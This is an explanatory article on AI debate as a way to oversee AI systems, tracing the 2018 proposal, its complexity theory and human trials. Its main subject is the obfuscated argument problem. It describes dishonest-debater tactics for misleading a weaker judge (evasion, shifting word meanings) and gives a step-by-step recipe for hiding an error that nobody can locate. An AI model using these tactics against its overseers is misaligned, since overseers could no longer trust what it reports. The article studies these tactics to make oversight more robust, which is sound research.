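# Obfuscated arguments in AI debate: why an expert's justified confidence may not fit into an argument a layperson can check

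## The debate proposal of 2018 and the first trials with people

AI debate is a method for training or checking AI systems in which two systems argue over a question and a judge decides which one wins. The judge, a person or a weaker AI system standing in for one, knows less than the debaters. Researchers hope to use debate on questions that no available judge could answer alone, such as whether a long piece of research is sound or whether a plan has a hidden drawback. The main known obstacle is the obfuscated argument, which reaches a false conclusion through an error that both debaters know is there but neither can find.

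Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while working at OpenAI. They started from a limit on human feedback. For some tasks, a person can show the machine what to do. For others, a person can't perform the task but can recognise a good performance. Few people could steer a simulated robot joint by joint through a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it landed one. For still other tasks, a person can neither demonstrate the task nor reliably judge the answer, which may have a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Rewarding whatever looks good then encourages lazy and wrong answers. In *Writeup*, their account of trials at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson.

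A second system could point out flaws to the judge. But its criticisms can also be mistaken or dishonest, so they need to be criticised in turn, and so on. Debate turns this regress into a game between two players.

### One path through a large tree

In a debate, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In training, a model plays both sides against itself and learns whatever wins. After training, the model can simply give its opening answer without holding the debate.

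Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska, the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of objection and reply, without listing everything that bears on the choice, until neither expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

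The full argument behind such an exchange can be drawn as an argument tree. The main claim is at the top, and each claim is supported by the subclaims below it, down to the leaves, which are statements simple enough for the judge to check directly. A recursive debate follows one path from the top to one leaf.

Counting prime numbers, another of the 2018 paper's examples, shows why one path can be enough. There are 82,025 primes below 1,048,576 (2 to the power of 20). Suppose that Alice, one of the debaters, claims there are 82,026. The judge cannot count them all, so Alice has to split her claim. She says that 43,390 of the primes lie in the lower half of the range and 38,636 in the upper half. The judge can check that these add up to her total. But if the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false as well. Bob, the other debater, picks the count for the upper half, where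 the true figure is 38,635. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again picks a false count, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime, and Alice loses.

The tree has 2^20 leaves, a little over a million, and the judge has done 20 additions and checked one leaf. If Alice had told the truth, every path Bob could choose would have ended at a correct leaf. The same method works on arguments that form long chains, since a debater can state the conclusion of the first half and let the opponent choose which half to dispute.

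All of this depends on Bob pointing to the faulty branch every time. If the tree has one bad leaf and Bob guesses at each fork, he reaches it about once in a million debates.

Irving and colleagues bet that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

### What a weak judge can decide in theory

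The proposal came with a theorem from computational complexity theory, the field that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Working alone, H can answer the problems in the class P. If one debater hands H a solution to check, it reaches NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find. With two debaters, Alice picks a statement x₀, Bob picks a reply x₁, and Alice wins if H accepts whatever Bob picks. Further rounds add further alternations:

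$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind cover exactly PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom perfectly played debate gives the right answer. The class includes prime counting, as well as running a simulation for an exponential number of steps, as long as the simulation's state stays small enough to write down.

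The mathematics behind the proposal was partly old, but applying it to supervising AI was new. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics to work on alternating Turing machines by Chandra and colleagues in 1981, and mentions a related model of competing provers by Feige and Kilian in 1997.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who always find the best move. Irving and colleagues said so and described the complexity results as analogies. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a later paper in the same line of theory, calls the assumption too strong. Beth Barnes, who worked on the human trials, called it "a totally unreasonable assumption" in an interview with Filan (2021).

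*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) makes the judge's share of the work look even smaller, under the same assumption. They count how many bits of the question and the transcript a judge has to read, and call this number debate query complexity. If a circuit of s logic gates can solve a problem, Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts this or gives the address of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of log₂ s + 3 bits. They then apply the same method to the judge's own computation and show that every problem debate can efficiently decide needs only a number of queries proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input.

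For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of queries the judge needs at around 20. This is close to the minimum, because a judge must read at least log₂ n bits whenever every bit of an n-bit input matters. If the circuit has n² gates, a trillion in this case, their formula gives 43. These small numbers measure only the judge's effort. Bob must find the one bad gate among the trillion, which he can do because the model gives debaters unlimited computing power. The paper lists debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

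### From pixels to people

In 2018 language models could not hold a serious argument, so Irving and colleagues first tried debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the six pixels, the correct digit won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these games the liar had to name a false digit at the start. When the liar could change its claim during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

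These debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge. The game is so small that this search comes close to perfect play, the condition under which the theorem holds. The experiment therefore supports the idea that honesty has an advantage when both players are nearly perfect, but it has little bearing on players who can't search the whole game.

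"AI safety via debate" also raised other doubts, mostly about the judge. A debate might be about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters may narrow their disagreement to one inference, but that inference can still be full of words the judge doesn't know. Or a debate may run to 100 statements when the judge can hold only three in mind at once. The paper left it to experiments to find out whether people can judge such fragments well enough.

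*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argued for running those experiments with people as the debaters instead of waiting for better AI. It also set out what makes a good test question. The experimenters must know the true answer, and some false answer must sound plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check a few facts. The full argument must be longer than the debate allows, since otherwise the honest debater could just write it out. In an early informal trial, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge who followed the debate live misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake.

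The research organisation Ought (2020) gathered some evidence on judging fragments by having participants evaluate arguments about movie reviews one step at a time. Participants who saw only the top-level claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Evaluating the steps one or two levels down worked better across a range of settings. Ought describes the analysis as exploratory and claims only that the method can distinguish some valid arguments from some invalid ones.

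### The physics trials of 2019 and 2020

The longer effort took place at OpenAI. Barnes and colleagues took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require little mathematics but a careful grasp of concepts. In one, the reader must work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two debaters who understood the physics argued before a judge who did not. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, and the other argued for a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most 10 minutes on the debate.

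The choice of questions limited what the trials could test. The team worried little about formal mathematics and wanted questions that called for fuzzier reasoning, with no single decisive argument. It also wanted answers that rested on understanding. A puzzle about slinkies caused trouble because videos clearly show what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a good explanation of why. The team did not expect debate to handle cases where an expert knows the answer only from having seen it happen.

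Finding judges took several attempts. The first were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, who tended to rush. The team then tried smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. The debates still didn't work reliably, which suggests that careless judging was not the main problem. For later rounds, Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* a screening test that required judges to answer five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The second condition was meant to ensure that the puzzles were still hard for the judges.

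In August 2020 Barnes advertised for outsiders who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. By then judges had five minutes for the final round.

Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for the work. The team had dropped statistical comparison with baselines because it was slow. Instead, they ran debates, looked for a way the dishonest side could win, changed the rules and tried again. The trials are therefore decent evidence that a particular trick works on attentive judges, but poor evidence of how often it would work.

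### Pinning down the dishonest debater

The first debates were in free text, and the dishonest debater's best tactic was to evade questions. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if an iceberg's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater understood the question, but asked for a definition of "varying" and slipped in a new question. The judge lost track of which objections had not been answered. A dishonest debater who set the terms of the debate could also break the problem down in a misleading way, then make only true claims about each part.

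Barnes argued in the interview that a better reader would not have solved this. When two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson listening to them has no way to know which alleged mistake to look into, although the debaters do know.

So the team imposed rounds. In each round, both debaters simultaneously present an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, then raise objections to the other's argument. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections, and one challenged objection becomes the only topic of the next round, so debaters can no longer change the subject. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. To catch arguments whose claims are all true but misleading together, the team added a standing question to each round about which answer is better given the subclaims, and the honest debater can steer the debate to that question too.

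The team still had to decide who picks the branch. If chance decides which debater picks, the dishonest one can keep steering back to the same question and the debate never reaches a leaf. The team therefore required a debater to give up a small part of their score to pick the next branch. An honest debater who knows where the error lies can do this several times, reach the error, win, and recover the lost points, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument loses points without finding an error.

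### Words that change their meaning

Once the debates had structure, a second tactic became prominent, which Barnes and colleagues again illustrate with primes. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The debater supports this by claiming that there are three primes "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". If the opponent disputes the first subclaim, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5; if the second, 5 and 7. The total counts 5 twice, but each subclaim survives because a recursive debate examines only one of them.

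In a case this simple, the honest debater can ask what "between" means. The physics puzzles were harder. In one, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this implies nothing about the total displacement. If it includes the air, a higher displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't rise. Honest debaters could not reliably get this across to a judge in 250 characters, several rounds into the debate.

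The solution was cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy and quote its answer to the judge. The copy doesn't know which branch the debate has since taken, so it can't tell which meaning would be convenient. If it commits to "more than 5 and at most 10", the claim of two primes in that interval is false and the honest debater attacks it. If it includes 5 in both intervals, the honest debater attacks the step from the two subclaims to the total. If its answers vary, the honest debater can ask several times and show the judge the contradiction.

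Barnes first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, which is impractical for a large tree. Cross-examination commits debaters to their claims in much the same way, without the writing. It relies on the debaters being copies of one model, so that the honest debater can predict the other's answers and use them to choose a branch. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes. In one, a debater surprised by an answer could return to the point where the disputed term first came up and replay the debate from there. In another, a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate answered in the debater's place.

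In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long, far too long for the judge to read. This proof, too, assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Claims that are too sure of themselves

Debaters often have to state probabilities, and a plain win-or-lose rule rewards overstating confidence. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true, where the honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100.

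The team replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average score to a debater who reports their true probability. Under a logarithmic rule, a debater scores the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. When the claim is true, the bluffer scores ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points, more than the honest debater. When it is false, the bluffer scores ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 points, less. Since the claim is true 98% of the time, the bluffer averages about 0.09 points less than the honest debater, and a model trained to maximise its expected score learns not to bluff.

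Another rule change let debaters give conditional probabilities for claims that depend on each other. An honest debater may be sure that A and B are not both true without knowing which is false. Giving each a separate probability of 50% would suggest a 25% chance that both are true. Under the new rule, the debater could instead say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that B has no chance if A is true.

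Barnes told Filan that the team kept asking whether a tweak to the mechanism could fix each failure or whether the problem was fundamental. Evasion and ambiguity were fixable, but an error in a dishonest debater's argument that neither side could find was a fundamental problem. Structured rounds, payments and cross-examination help a debater show the judge an error if the debater knows where it is or can work that out from the opponent's answers. A debater who knows only that there must be an error somewhere doesn't know which branch to pay for, even if both sides speak plainly and the judge is patient.

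## 2020: arguments with an error that neither debater can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem. The tactic worked despite all the rules they had added to the debate, and they had no fix for it.

Years earlier, Geoffrey Irving and others had raised the theoretical worry that the best move in a debate may be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano presented as new their observation that, in ordinary-language debates between people, a dishonest debater could frequently create such a situation in a way that looked much like honest play. This suggested that a fairly general dishonest strategy might exploit the weakness, so the problem might extend beyond a few odd questions.

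### Two arguments that look the same to a judge

An argument is obfuscated when it meets four conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of false steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that random checks, or any other simple search, will probably miss the false steps.
- Neither debater knows where the false steps are, so the honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

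Some honest arguments look the same. Both debaters know the conclusion is true, but the argument is long and conjunctive, meaning it fails if any step fails. It is also too large for anyone to find a flaw by random search. The dishonest debater then claims that it contains enough errors to make it fail, but that they can't locate them.

In both the honest and the obfuscated case, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater thinks is unlikely enough to contain an error that it can be trusted, while the other thinks an error is too likely. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and, if it is obfuscated, exactly one is false. A judge who checks 20 steps of an obfuscated argument at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one. If the judge initially thinks the two cases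 equally likely, finding no error in 20 steps raises the probability that the argument is honest from 50% to about 50.5%.

Barnes and Christiano add the condition that the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have pointed out any error in a long argument. If the debater could, the opponent's failure to point one out would be good evidence that the argument is sound, just as it is when a capable critic can't name a mistake in a two-page proof. But the claim that the opponent would have found any error may be false, or the debater may not know whether it is true. Or the debater may know it only from having seen many similar cases, which is hard to put into a debate.

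Later papers state the problem more briefly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a claim split into subclaims, one of which is false, where neither debater knows which. The opponent can then only guess at random. Even an honest debater who picks the correct branch nine times out of ten would reach the false leaf in only about 12% of debates if there were 20 forks in a row.

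According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a dishonest debater can, with little computation, force the honest one to solve an intractable problem in order to win. Irving and colleagues had hypothesized the opposite, that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one.

### A number that is easy to call composite and hard to factor

The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two very large primes. Multiplying two primes is easy, but recovering them from a product this large is extremely hard. The debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself.

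The honest debater can show that RSA-2048 is composite without finding any of its factors. Fermat's little theorem implies that if an odd number N is prime, then 2 to the power of N − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For example, 2 to the power of 14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, so 15 can't be prime. This calculation doesn't use the factors 3 and 5. Computers can run tests of this type quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits. The honest debater reports that such a test labels RSA-2048 composite and supports the test with two claims: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it labels a number composite.

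The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. Together, these claims imply that it has no prime factors. The test has shown that RSA-2048 is composite, so the honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but doesn't know which one to attack.

Taken literally, this version lets the honest debater immediately identify at least one false claim, whatever X is, because one of the two primes lies below the square root of RSA-2048 and the other lies above it. Finding the false claim becomes hard again if the dishonest debater argues only about the smaller prime and uses X to split the range below the square root. An honest debater who could always say which side of X the smaller prime lies on could find that prime by repeating the question with a little over a thousand values of X. Choosing the right branch every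 time therefore amounts to factoring the number.

A post from June 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, avoids the gap by using many intervals. The dishonest debater divides the integers up to the number into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no prime factor of the number. At most two of these claims are false. The opponent can only check the intervals one by one, which takes as long as checking the whole argument and removes the advantage of following a single path.

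The honest debater can say that the dishonest side's argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof behind the primality test. If both sides keep expanding their steps, each argument ends at a statement that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. Barnes and Christiano found no clever way for their rules to distinguish the two cases. The judge would instead have to check enough of the honest argument to be satisfied that it contains no error. If that many checks were feasible, the debate would be unnecessary, because both debaters could write out their whole proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

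They did not think this particular example would defeat debate. A proof that a primality test works is fairly short, and looking for a mistake in it is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The honest debater could probably explain this to the judge, who would then treat the opponent's failure to find a mistake as evidence for the proof and disregard the honest debater's failure to find a factor. The judge could also refuse to accept any argument that rests on a problem known to be intractable. Barnes told Filan that the troublesome arguments need not look cryptographic and can simply be a lot of confusing claims about physics. Mistakes in real proofs can also be hard to find, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

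### One false leaf among four, or among a million

An example from formal logic shows how a debater can spread the possible locations of an error evenly over a tree. Suppose F is false and the dishonest debater wants to defend it. The debater picks some proposition A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"). An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so A ⇒ F is false if A is true. Otherwise, the claim A is false. One of the two claims is wrong either way, and knowing which one requires knowing whether A is true.

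Next the debater splits each claim again. To defend A, they choose a proposition B, also 50% likely, and claim:

- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

To defend A ⇒ F, they choose a third such proposition, C, and claim:

- C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Both splits are valid, because in each pair the second claim is that the first implies the statement under attack. So if all four leaves were true, F would have to be true.

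Suppose first that A is true. Both claims in its defence are then true, since each ends in A. But A ⇒ F is false, so the error must be in the argument for A ⇒ F. If C is true, C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is false, and the longer claim is true because its condition is false. If C is false, C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is true and the longer claim is false.

Suppose A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, and so are both claims that defend it. The error is on the other side, where B determines its location in the same way.

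| A | The proposition that matters | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| True | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| False | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| False | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of one quarter. Exactly one of the four leaves is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

The slightly odd form of the claims above keeps the number of errors at one, because a true claim always splits into two true claims and a false claim into one true and one false. If the debater had instead defended A with B and B ⇒ A, the leaf B could be false even when A was true, and the tree might contain several false leaves.

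The debater can repeat this to any depth, with a new 50% proposition for each claim. After 10 levels the tree has 1,024 leaves, and an opponent who guesses has just under a 0.1% chance of reaching the false one. After 20 levels the tree is as large as the one in the prime-counting debate, and the chance is about one in a million. Bob didn't have to guess in that debate, because he could tell which count was false.

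In the logic debate, an opponent who knew whether A, B and C were true could also find the error directly, so the construction needs propositions whose truth neither debater can work out. It also doesn't show how a judge would check the leaves, since B ⇒ A still contains the disputed A. The example shows that an error can be spread evenly over an arbitrarily large tree, but not that ordinary subjects contain propositions that would allow this.

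### A recipe for other subjects

Barnes and Christiano suggest that they often do, and describe a general method:

1. Start with an answer to defend, which may or may not be true.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the subclaim is substantial enough that, if it is false but the judge assumes it is true, it supports the answer.
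4. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.

The debater then does the same for each of the claims that this produces.

The 50% figure matters because it gives the honest debater no reason to attack one part of the argument rather than the other. When the answer is wrong, the error is either in the subclaim or in the step from the subclaim to the answer. The honest debater would attack the subclaim if it were obviously false, and the step if the subclaim were obviously true.

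The logic example follows this recipe. A debater defending A picks a proposition B that is about 50% likely and uses the subclaim "if A is false, then B is false", which is equivalent to B ⇒ A. This subclaim is always true when A is true, but when A is false it is true only if B is also false, which happens about half the time.

After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected many substantial, relevant falsehoods that the judge assumes are true. Enough of these make a false conclusion easy to support. The debater doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, and is better off not knowing, because the opponent is a copy of the same model and could use that knowledge to choose which branch to challenge.

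The recipe assumes that a debater can keep finding subclaims about which an expert is evenly unsure. An expert who knows that an answer is wrong usually knows a good deal about related questions, and this knowledge may move the expert's probabilities for many of the subclaims well away from 50%. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raises a similar doubt. An obfuscated argument has to spread its probability of error over many leaves, which is easy for prime factors but may be difficult for many other subjects, and people may be able to tell that it is difficult. The commenter suggests trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing itself to see what obstacles arise.

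A reply to the comment distinguishes weak cases from strong ones. Weak cases seem common. For example, when the task is to find the best of something, a debater may offer the best answer found so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. Giving the opponent more time or computing power usually exposes this. In a strong case such as factoring, the opponent has nothing to show until they find a factor, so moderate extra effort doesn't help. Nobody has shown how often strong cases occur outside mathematics.

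### The dishonest physics arguments

The team's main evidence that the recipe works outside logic comes from the physics puzzles in its trials. Barnes and Christiano published three argument trees for wrong answers to questions about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

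Each node of a tree holds a subquestion with two answers, one from the honest debater and one from the dishonest debater. The dishonest answers to the subquestions below a node must together imply the dishonest answer at that node. In one tree, for example, answering "yes" to two subquestions implies that the answer to the main question is "It speeds up." In a flawed tree, either a node does not follow from the nodes below it or a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one.

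Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw in these trees other than checking every node. A debater had to commit to one half of the tree at each early fork, when it was unclear which half contained the mistake. A reader of the post noticed that in the ball problem the honest debater had spread doubt equally over all parts of the argument. Someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have assigned the same probabilities.

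Dishonest debaters can also use such arguments in free-text debates, and the post links to a few examples. But evasion and ambiguity also work in free text, so it is unclear whether debaters need obfuscated arguments there, or how much those arguments contribute. Obfuscated arguments matter most under structured rules, which block the easier tactics.

An obvious gap in the evidence is that the team had not systematically shown the trees to other experts to see if they could find the errors. Barnes said this when asked under the post, and added that the team would be excited for others to try. In April 2021 she told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them," but had not robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works. Although she felt pessimistic herself, she did not think other people should necessarily believe the result.

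*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* draws a stronger conclusion from the same evidence. Its July 2026 revision says obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the trials, and infers that debates in some settings are likely to drift towards it. The trials do support the weaker claim that players looking for ways to win came across this tactic, and Barnes and Christiano thought it had caused serious problems in their debates. But the published trees were constructed deliberately, and nobody counted how often the tactic came up or how often it won.

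*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in later free-text debates between people, who could quote evidence and interact with the judges. This is some evidence that the problem doesn't arise everywhere, but it is weak evidence about long technical arguments. The paper leaves open whether obfuscated arguments will become an obstacle in future debates on harder questions.

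A trial could settle more by showing an expert several trees for wrong answers, some obfuscated and some with ordinary mistakes, and measuring how quickly the expert reached the false step. Even a negative result would leave some doubt, because, as Barnes noted in the comments, AI models may be able to use this strategy even if people aren't naturally very good at it.

### Arguing about the form of the argument

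An honest debater who can't find the error could try to discredit the whole argument instead. Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might identify an argument as obfuscated.

Obfuscated arguments have two features that honest arguments can share, so a judge who rejected every argument with these features would reject some true answers along with the false ones. The first is that the argument doesn't match how anyone actually came to believe the conclusion. An honest argument may also differ from the expert's original reasoning, because an expert who used shortcuts to reach the answer must either justify each one to the judge or do without it. The second is that the argument is long, complicated and conjunctive. Honest physics arguments could also become long and fairly conjunctive when the team wrote them out for laypeople.

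A reader proposed that the honest debater stop searching for the false step and open a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons may be hard to defend in front of a judge. An experienced physicist, for example, may feel that one approach to a problem will be messier than another. That feeling can be reliable, but it comes from having solved many problems, and a layperson has no way to check it.

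She also made clear that the dishonest debater doesn't have to fool the expert. The honest debater may find the argument quite suspicious, but the problem remains if they can't explain why to the judge.

Her own experience suggests that this works better in some subjects than in others. She told Filan that for a puzzle in mechanics, she might find an argument fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces, but for quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable approach looks like. A new debate about the form of an argument may therefore help only when the judge already has some feel for the subject, as with the primality test. This is a serious limit on the proposal, because debate is most useful for questions where the judge knows little.

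### The same problem without an opponent

Obfuscation can also arise without a dishonest debater. Barnes and Christiano expected a similar problem in iterated amplification, Christiano's method for training a model on hard questions by splitting them into easier ones. A person breaks a question into subquestions, gives them to a model and combines its answers. A new model then learns to imitate the person and the first model working together, so the person can give it harder subquestions. After several rounds, the model's answers should match those of a very large tree of people who each do a small part of the work.

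In this setting, the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a breakdown that includes subquestions the model doesn't know how to answer. For example, suppose someone splits the question about RSA-2048 into a million subquestions, each asking whether a certain interval contains a prime factor. A model that always answers "no" will be right on all but one or two of them, but the person who combines the answers will wrongly conclude that the number is prime.

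An unlucky way of splitting the question is enough to produce the wrong answer here, even if nobody lies or tries to win. Barnes explained that you can't always tell the resulting tree of subquestions from a good one that reaches the right answer unless you unpack the whole tree. Amplification does have the advantage that nobody gains from choosing a bad breakdown, whereas debate training rewards a dishonest debater for finding one.

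### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

When a debate follows one path, the judge has to trust the branches it skips. Barnes told Filan that a transcript is therefore not convincing on its own. It supports the winner's answer only if the unchallenged claims were correct. The judge can reasonably assume they were if the opponent would have challenged any false claim. But if the opponent can't tell which claims are false, the lack of a challenge is very little evidence that a branch is correct.

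The original theorem avoided this by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had never expected real models to be that powerful, but they had hoped that models would learn clever ways of representing a problem and use them to guide the judge through a human-readable argument too long for anyone to write down. They now considered that hope too optimistic. If the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that it has the resources to verify.

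They concluded that debaters who run in polynomial time can establish only what lies in the complexity class MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin gives Arthur a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, possibly using random numbers to decide what to check. If the claim is true, some proof will convince Arthur with high probability, and if it is false, every proof has only a low probability of convincing him. MA is close to NP, except that the checker may use randomness.

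For a question 100 bits long, an argument whose length grows with the cube of the question's length has a million steps, which two machines can write out and check. A binary tree of depth 100 has about 10^30 leaves. Researchers hoped that debate would let the machines handle this tree too by visiting only 100 forks, but that requires someone to know which way to turn at each fork.

A reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in language the judge understands, read each other's, and then quote the faulty passages. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagined people would run debate in practice. However, it takes time proportional to the length of the argument, so it limits debate to the complexity class MA.

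The conclusion about MA rests on the team's failure to find a way of separating obfuscated arguments from honest ones, not on a proof that covers every possible set of rules. It also allows for exceptions. If debaters can reliably find flaws in some restricted class of arguments, a judge can still trust a single path through an argument in that class, however large the argument is.

Size is also less of a problem when an argument is robust, meaning that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. Suppose an argument fails only if at least 10% of its steps are false. If it does fail, 50 random checks will find a false step more than 99% of the time. In a conjunctive argument of 1,000 steps with one false step, 50 random checks will find that step 5% of the time.

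Debate can still be useful within these limits, since machines can write and check arguments far too large for an unaided person. But those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used to train the model, and Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification that is small or robust enough. When a model recommends a plan because of the plan's consequences, they wanted the model to report those consequences. If the model correctly predicts a harmful consequence but can't establish it with an argument of manageable size, the judge has no reliable way to reward the model for reporting it.

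Researchers still treat this as the central difficulty. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what developers would have to show before relying on a system trained with debate. One requirement is that debates reach nearly the same results as people would by expanding the whole argument. The sketch identifies obfuscated arguments as the primary way this could fail, and requires a proof that the chosen rules prevent this failure.

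*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes a more modest way to use debate in the worst case, with judges deciding only when one side has given positive proof of its position. These judges leave some questions open and no longer treat a debater's failure to refute an argument as proof that it is right.

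## Why an expert's short reasoning becomes a long argument for a layperson

Experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer, but Barnes and Christiano think they can much less often write an argument for it that a layperson could check. Such an argument would have to take a reasonable time to write, use only steps the layperson can understand and verify, and still justify 90% confidence in the answer. Nobody has counted the questions of either kind, and Barnes and Christiano say only that the set experts can answer confidently "seems much larger" than the set they can argue for in this way. If Barnes and Christiano are right, a judge can't just demand a short, checkable argument from each side, because on many questions the honest debater won't have one. The judge then has to consider long arguments, some of which will be obfuscated.

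Some of the gap exists because experts trust certain concepts from experience and can't derive them from anything simpler. The rest exists because an expert's concepts keep an argument short, and a judge who lacks those concepts needs a much longer one.

### Melting ice in three steps or ten

A physicist can show in three steps that the water level doesn't rise when an ice cube floating in a glass of water melts. Suppose the ice weighs 100 grams and has a volume of about 109 cubic centimetres. While it floats, 100 cubic centimetres are below the surface and 9 are above it. The ice melts into 100 cubic centimetres of water, which exactly fill the space that the ice took up below the surface.

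A layperson may suspect that the 9 cubic centimetres above the surface have to go somewhere. If they also doubt what physicists say about buoyancy, the physicist has to justify each step.

| The physicist's step | What a doubter may want to check |
|---|---|
| Floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water. | 1. The ice is at rest, so the water pushes it up with a force equal to its weight. 2. How hard water pushes on a surface depends on depth, not on the material behind the surface. 3. So the water pushes the ice up as hard as it would push up water filling the same space. 4. That water would neither rise nor sink, so the push equals its weight. 5. So the ice weighs as much as the water it pushes aside. |
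| The ice melts into the same weight of water. | 6. Melting doesn't change its weight. 7. No water evaporates or spills. |
| The meltwater fills the space that the ice took up below the surface. | 8. The meltwater is as dense as the water in the glass. 9. Equal weights of equally dense liquids have equal volumes. 10. The level depends only on the total volume below the surface. |

The three steps have become ten, and a doubter could still ask why the push depends only on depth. If each of the ten steps were split into three, the argument would have 30. The longer version also reveals conditions the physicist didn't state. For example, step 8 fails for freshwater ice in salt water, where the water level rises slightly.

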